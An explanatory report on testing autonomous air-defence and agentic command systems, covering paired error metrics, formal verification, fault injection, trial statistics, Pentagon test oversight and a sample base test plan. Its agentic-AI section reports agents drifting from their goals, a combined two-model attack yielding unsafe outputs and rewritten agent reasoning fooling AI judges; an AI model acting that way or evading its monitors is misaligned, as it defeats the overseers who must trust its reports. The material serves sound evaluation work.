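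People below the captain also need to be free to refuse. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label. A captain can make objections easier by asking for them before each shot and promising not to punish anyone who holds fire within the rules and turns out to be wrong. That promise would have to hold even after a missile had hit the ship, and many navies might find it hard to keep.

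## How are authority limits and abstention defaults tested?

Testers have to find out whether safeguards that look reliable in the design, such as an officer's veto or a gun that disarms itself when its link fails, still work when a radar is faulty, the officer is exhausted or an enemy is trying to deceive them. They also have to measure whether the system stops real attacks, because a gun that never fires would pass any test that only counted mistaken hits on aircraft such as airliners.

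### Measures that need an opposite

Suppose testers show three versions of the frigate's computer the same 1,000 contacts, of which 100 are threats.

| Version | Harmless contacts fired on | Threats missed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fires | 900 | 0 | 10% |
| Never fires | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Tries to tell them apart | 9 | 5 | 98.6% |

The version that never fires is right 90% of the time and lets every missile through. Testers will notice only if they count unintended actions and missed threats separately. Other common measures have the same weakness, so each needs a partner:

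| Measure | How a bad design gets a perfect score | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended actions | Never acts | Missed threats |
| Collisions | Turns away from everything | Needless manoeuvres |
| Errors in the cases it decides itself | Decides only the easiest cases | Coverage |
| Share of requests answered in time | Sends almost no requests | Requests sent, compared with cases that needed one |
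| Time the operator spends overloaded | Never asks the operator anything | Mistakes that a request would have prevented |
| Share of the machine's mistakes that a person stops | The person stops everything | Correct actions that the person also stops |

Combining wrong engagements and missed threats into a single score again hides the difference between them. With the penalties used earlier (100 for a wrong engagement and 20 for a missed threat), five wrong engagements score the same as 25 missed threats, even though airline passengers and the frigate's crew would probably disagree about which result is better.

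The share of a system's shots that are correct depends on the mix of threats and harmless contacts it encounters. Suppose a system engages 98% of threats and 1% of harmless contacts. In a test with 100 of each, 99% of its shots are correct. On a deployment with 10 threats and 10,000 harmless contacts, it would fire about 10 correct shots and 100 wrong ones. Testers should therefore report the error rate for each type of contact, not the share of shots that were correct.

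The OFFSET commanders' average overload was low, but some periods were much worse, so a test should report the worst 10 minutes as well as the average. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. For example, a classifier's accuracy can rise because it has become better at recognising fishing boats that nobody would have fired at.

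### Testing the permissions, then the people

The permission logic is the easiest part to check because testers don't need a ship. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes formal verification, which uses mathematics to examine every state a system can reach instead of a sample. Suppose the gun's permission depends on whether the link is up, whether approval is absent, current or expired, whether the target is labeled "missile", "aircraft" or "unknown", whether automatic mode is on, and whether the ship is in the approved area. Software can check all 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations and every order in which they can occur.

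One requirement would be that the gun never fires at an "aircraft" or "unknown" contact without current approval. A gun that never fires would meet this requirement, so testers also need to require that the gun can always engage a "missile" that meets every limit. Checking the system against these requirements may also reveal timing faults, such as an approval that expires between the computer's last check and the shot, but it can't show that a contact's label is correct. The Department of Defense says these methods become expensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

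Rules can also work as written and still be dangerous. In system-theoretic process analysis, engineers take each command and ask what happens if the system fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong moment, continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The guidebook describes a team that did this before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already passed its mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between person and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe was possibly unsafe.

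Engineers use simulated encounters to test the judgement behind the labels, and ran up to 75 million of them to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. Software can automatically vary the weather, sensor noise and flight paths, and search for cases where a tiny change reverses the decision. If the frigate's computer holds fire on an aircraft at 249 metres a second but recommends firing at 251, testers should fly a real aircraft past the radar at about that speed, with the launchers disabled.

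The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, acknowledges that live tests can't cover every kind of combat. DOT&E therefore relies partly on simulation but wants the simulations continually checked against physical tests. These checks matter because a simulator reproduces its developers' assumptions. If every simulated ship has working identification equipment, even 10 million encounters with friendly jets won't reproduce the conditions in which the USS Gettysburg shot one down.

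Recorded incidents include some situations that a simulator's designers didn't imagine. Testers could replay the radar tracks from the USS Vincennes on a new display and see whether officers notice that the airliner is climbing. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the identification code or when a report arrives. But the recorded pilot can't respond to a new radio call, so the replay stops being realistic once the new crew acts differently from the original one.

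Developers also know the famous cases and may tune a system to pass them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that contains none of the cases they used for training.

Fail-safe defaults matter only when something fails, so testers have to cause failures. The guidebook suggests bad inputs, slow or dead networks and system crashes. For the frigate's armed escort boat, testers could cut the link at random moments and time how long the gun stays active after the cut, which should never exceed 20 seconds. They should do this with other boats nearby, because another vessel may hit a boat that stops, as happened in the Navy test off California that Reuters reported. They should also test combinations of faults, because the destruction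 of flight 752 followed four errors. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a team could test every pair on real equipment and the larger groups in simulation.

The next tests are exercises with real operators. The manual requires testers to evaluate the system's accuracy and response time, and also whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. If every recommendation in an exercise is right, an officer who approves them all gets a perfect score, and the testers don't learn whether that officer would veto a wrong one. Testers therefore need to plant mistakes without telling the officers how many. They also need to keep the mistakes fairly rare, because officers who expect one every few minutes will be more suspicious than they would be at sea.

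A test with few planted mistakes gives only a rough estimate of how often officers catch them. If officers stop 45 of 50, their measured success rate is 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. Workload is even harder to measure. DOT&E reports that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. An officer filling in a form afterwards may not remember a four-minute overload, so testers should also record how long each answer took during the test.

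Testing has to continue once a system is in service. The guidebook says complete testing beforehand is often impossible, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring and red teams, which deliberately try to make the system fail. The manual calls for support for automatic alerts and for ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. The incident repository in the fiscal 2027 defence bill would help spread the lessons. But somebody has to act on the data, and on the Gettysburg, the people on watch didn't know the identification equipment had failed even though it had been faulty for days.

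### What 300 clean trials show

Serious failures are rare, so a test may not produce any. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But if the frigate wrongly fired on 1% of harmless aircraft and met 200 of them, it would have an 87% chance of firing on at least one. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or more than eight years at 10 a day.

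Abstention weakens the evidence about the computer's own error rate. If the computer passed 270 of the 300 cases to an officer, it made only 30 decisions itself, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 10%. The trials must also include the kind of case the claim covers, because 300 harmless contacts provide no evidence about how often the computer misses missiles.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. If engineers then fix the fault, the earlier trials were run on different software, so strictly the count starts again. Testers should also choose n beforehand so that they can't keep adding trials until the result looks good enough.

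The formula assumes independent trials, and test programmes rarely have them. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios that testers run 10 times each. If m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5, 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If all 10 runs always give the same result, the 300 trials count as only 30. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that correlated errors can make testers too confident even when their estimate of the average is sound. They add that systems built on the same AI model can fail together for the same reason. Four escort boats with identical software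 therefore don't provide four independent chances of getting a decision right.

The 3/n rule applies to cases drawn at random, but an opponent who adapts picks the cases in which the system is most likely to fail. If a red team makes 300 attempts and fails each time, that doesn't show that a real enemy would succeed less than 1% of the time. The red team may have had the wrong idea, too little time or no access to information the enemy has. Its report is more useful if it describes what the team tried, how much effort it spent and how close it came to succeeding.

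### AI agents in the command post

Phalanx follows fairly fixed rules, so testers know roughly what they are testing. Richard and colleagues examine agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing in its announcement. Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence current testing methods could justify.

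They reviewed 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and interviewed a dozen experts. They conclude that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. A fictional vignette illustrates each one:

| What testers assume | What happens in the vignette |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into types and sample each | Moving a repair unit and removing the main force's protection both count as "reassigning a unit" |
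| They know the inputs in advance | The system chooses which sensors to consult, so its evidence changes with the test conditions |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins after certification and brings its own rules of engagement |
| Repeated runs behave alike | Two staffs enter the same information and get different plans |
| Results stay valid until the software changes | The system passes its own inferences to the next watch as if they were observations |
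| The goal stays fixed | The system changes its priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has new intelligence or has misread the commander |
| Parts that work separately work together | Three sound plans assume different positions for the same forces |
| A person can supervise | Recommendations arrive so fast that approval becomes routine |

The handover vignette is probably the most relevant to a warship. If software recorded a mistaken belief as fact, such as the Gettysburg crew's belief that all friendly aircraft had landed, it could pass the mistake from watch to watch. The software's version number would not change, so it would not prompt a new test.

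According to Richard and colleagues, an officer can supervise a system effectively only if they understand what it is doing, what it will probably do next and where its limits lie. The officer also needs a good grasp of the situation, the authority and enough time to intervene, and few enough systems to watch. Richard and colleagues don't assess how to prove that these conditions hold, because that would take experiments with people and a stable measure of the system's behaviour. Until there are criteria for proving this, they write, the promise of human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator rather than on evidence".

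For the other seven assumptions, they recommend making ten narrow claims instead of one broad claim that the system is safe. Three concern the agent's task: the agent has a limited role, testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine, and a separate check blocks forbidden actions. Three more are that testers can detect a change in behaviour, trace its cause and correct it. The last four apply to groups of agents. Testers must show that evidence about the parts holds for the whole, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their source and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

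Some of the suggested methods are fairly simple. Testers can repeat an identical task to learn how much the results normally vary. They can run a frozen copy of the certified system on some of the live inputs to detect any growing difference from the system in service. They can also plant errors in the messages between agents. Any remaining uncertainty should have a named owner, and the test results should expire under specified conditions.

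Some experimental evidence supports testing whole groups. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which two AI models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests, yet an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. They also cite a finding that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing what it did, raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90%, which is a reason not to leave the grading to another AI model.

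But nobody has tried most of these methods on a military command system. Richard and colleagues infer the weaknesses from how agents work, and they note that classified programmes may already address some of them. The advice on expiry is still worth following, because it takes little effort and would help even with a simple gun whose radar or surroundings have changed.

### Who checks the tests

The Pentagon's rules don't yet cover the systems that worry Richard and colleagues. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. It lists what to measure but sets no pass marks, so each programme must decide how many mistakes to allow. In its annual report, DOT&E says it will overhaul its test policies and manuals. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office made 13 recommendations on test policy,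 including earlier involvement of testers and continuing advice from users. The Department of Defense fully accepted seven of them.

DOT&E now has far fewer people to do this work. CBS News reports that by law no weapon system can enter full production without the office's approval. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, arguing that much of its work was redundant and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts its earlier size at 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. Both give 30 after the cuts. By January 2026 the total in GAO's table had risen to 45, and the naval section had eight posts, down from 15 before the cuts.

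DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had merged or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

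These accounts come partly from staff facing cuts, who have a reason to stress the damage. Still, Breaking Defense mentions one gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A tester without that expertise may not know how to disrupt a link realistically, and so can't tell whether a lost-contact default will work.

Fast-track programmes get even less attention. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one accelerated route. DOT&E staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests. Testing is one of the main checks left on defensive weapons already exempt from senior review.

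### A test plan for one base

This example uses a coastal base with a few patrol drones and an air-defense battery that is allowed to intercept missiles and drones without human approval. An officer must approve any shot at an aircraft that might have people aboard. The numbers below are illustrative, and the base's commander should set the actual ones before anyone sees a test result.

| Under test | Test | Pass criteria |
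|---|---|---|
| Machine: permissions | Formal check of every reachable state | No unauthorised shot is possible, and no authorised interception is blocked |
| Machine: judgement | 3,000 harmless contacts and 300 threats in simulation | It engages no harmless contact, misses at most 5 threats, and decides at least 80% of missile and drone cases itself |
| Machine: movement | 3,000 simulated conflicts and 3,000 safe passes | No collisions, and needless turns in at most 5% of safe passes |
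| Machine: defaults | All 45 pairs of ten faults, on real equipment | Permission to fire lapses within 20 seconds of losing contact, and the drones stay clear of each other |
| Operator: speed | Requests at the rate of the worst plausible attack | 95% answered in time during the busiest 10 minutes, with no overload longer than 30 seconds |
| Operator: veto | 50 wrong recommendations hidden among 500 right ones | Stops at least 45 wrong ones and at most 25 right ones |
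| Both together | 300 harmless contacts and 100 threats, across 60 live or simulated scenarios with faults, a red team and several crews | No unintended engagements, at most 5 missed threats, and fewer mistakes than the machine makes alone |

The joint test is necessary because the machine and the operator can each pass their own tests and still do badly together. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of the cases it refers to an operator. An operator who stops 90% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones passes the veto test, but the final error rate is 5.25% (0.5% from wrong recommendations let through and 4.75% from right ones stopped). That is slightly worse than the machine alone, although holding fire by mistake may do less harm than firing by mistake. If the operator stopped only 2% of the right recommendations and still stopped 90% of the wrong ones, the error rate would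 fall to 2.4%.

At 20 contacts an hour, the joint test would take 20 hours, which a base could spread over a week. If the test produced no unintended engagements, the upper limit on their rate would be about 1% if all 300 harmless contacts were independent, but about 5% if each scenario counted as only one independent trial. The base shouldn't use such a result to justify automatic fire at aircraft that may have people aboard.

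If the base fails the joint test, the commander should narrow the machine's authority or add staff, without changing the pass marks. A pass should expire after six months, or sooner if the software, the radar or the expected threat changes. Any unintended engagement or near miss should suspend automatic fire until a named officer who doesn't work for the manufacturer has reviewed the records and signed an authorization to resume it.
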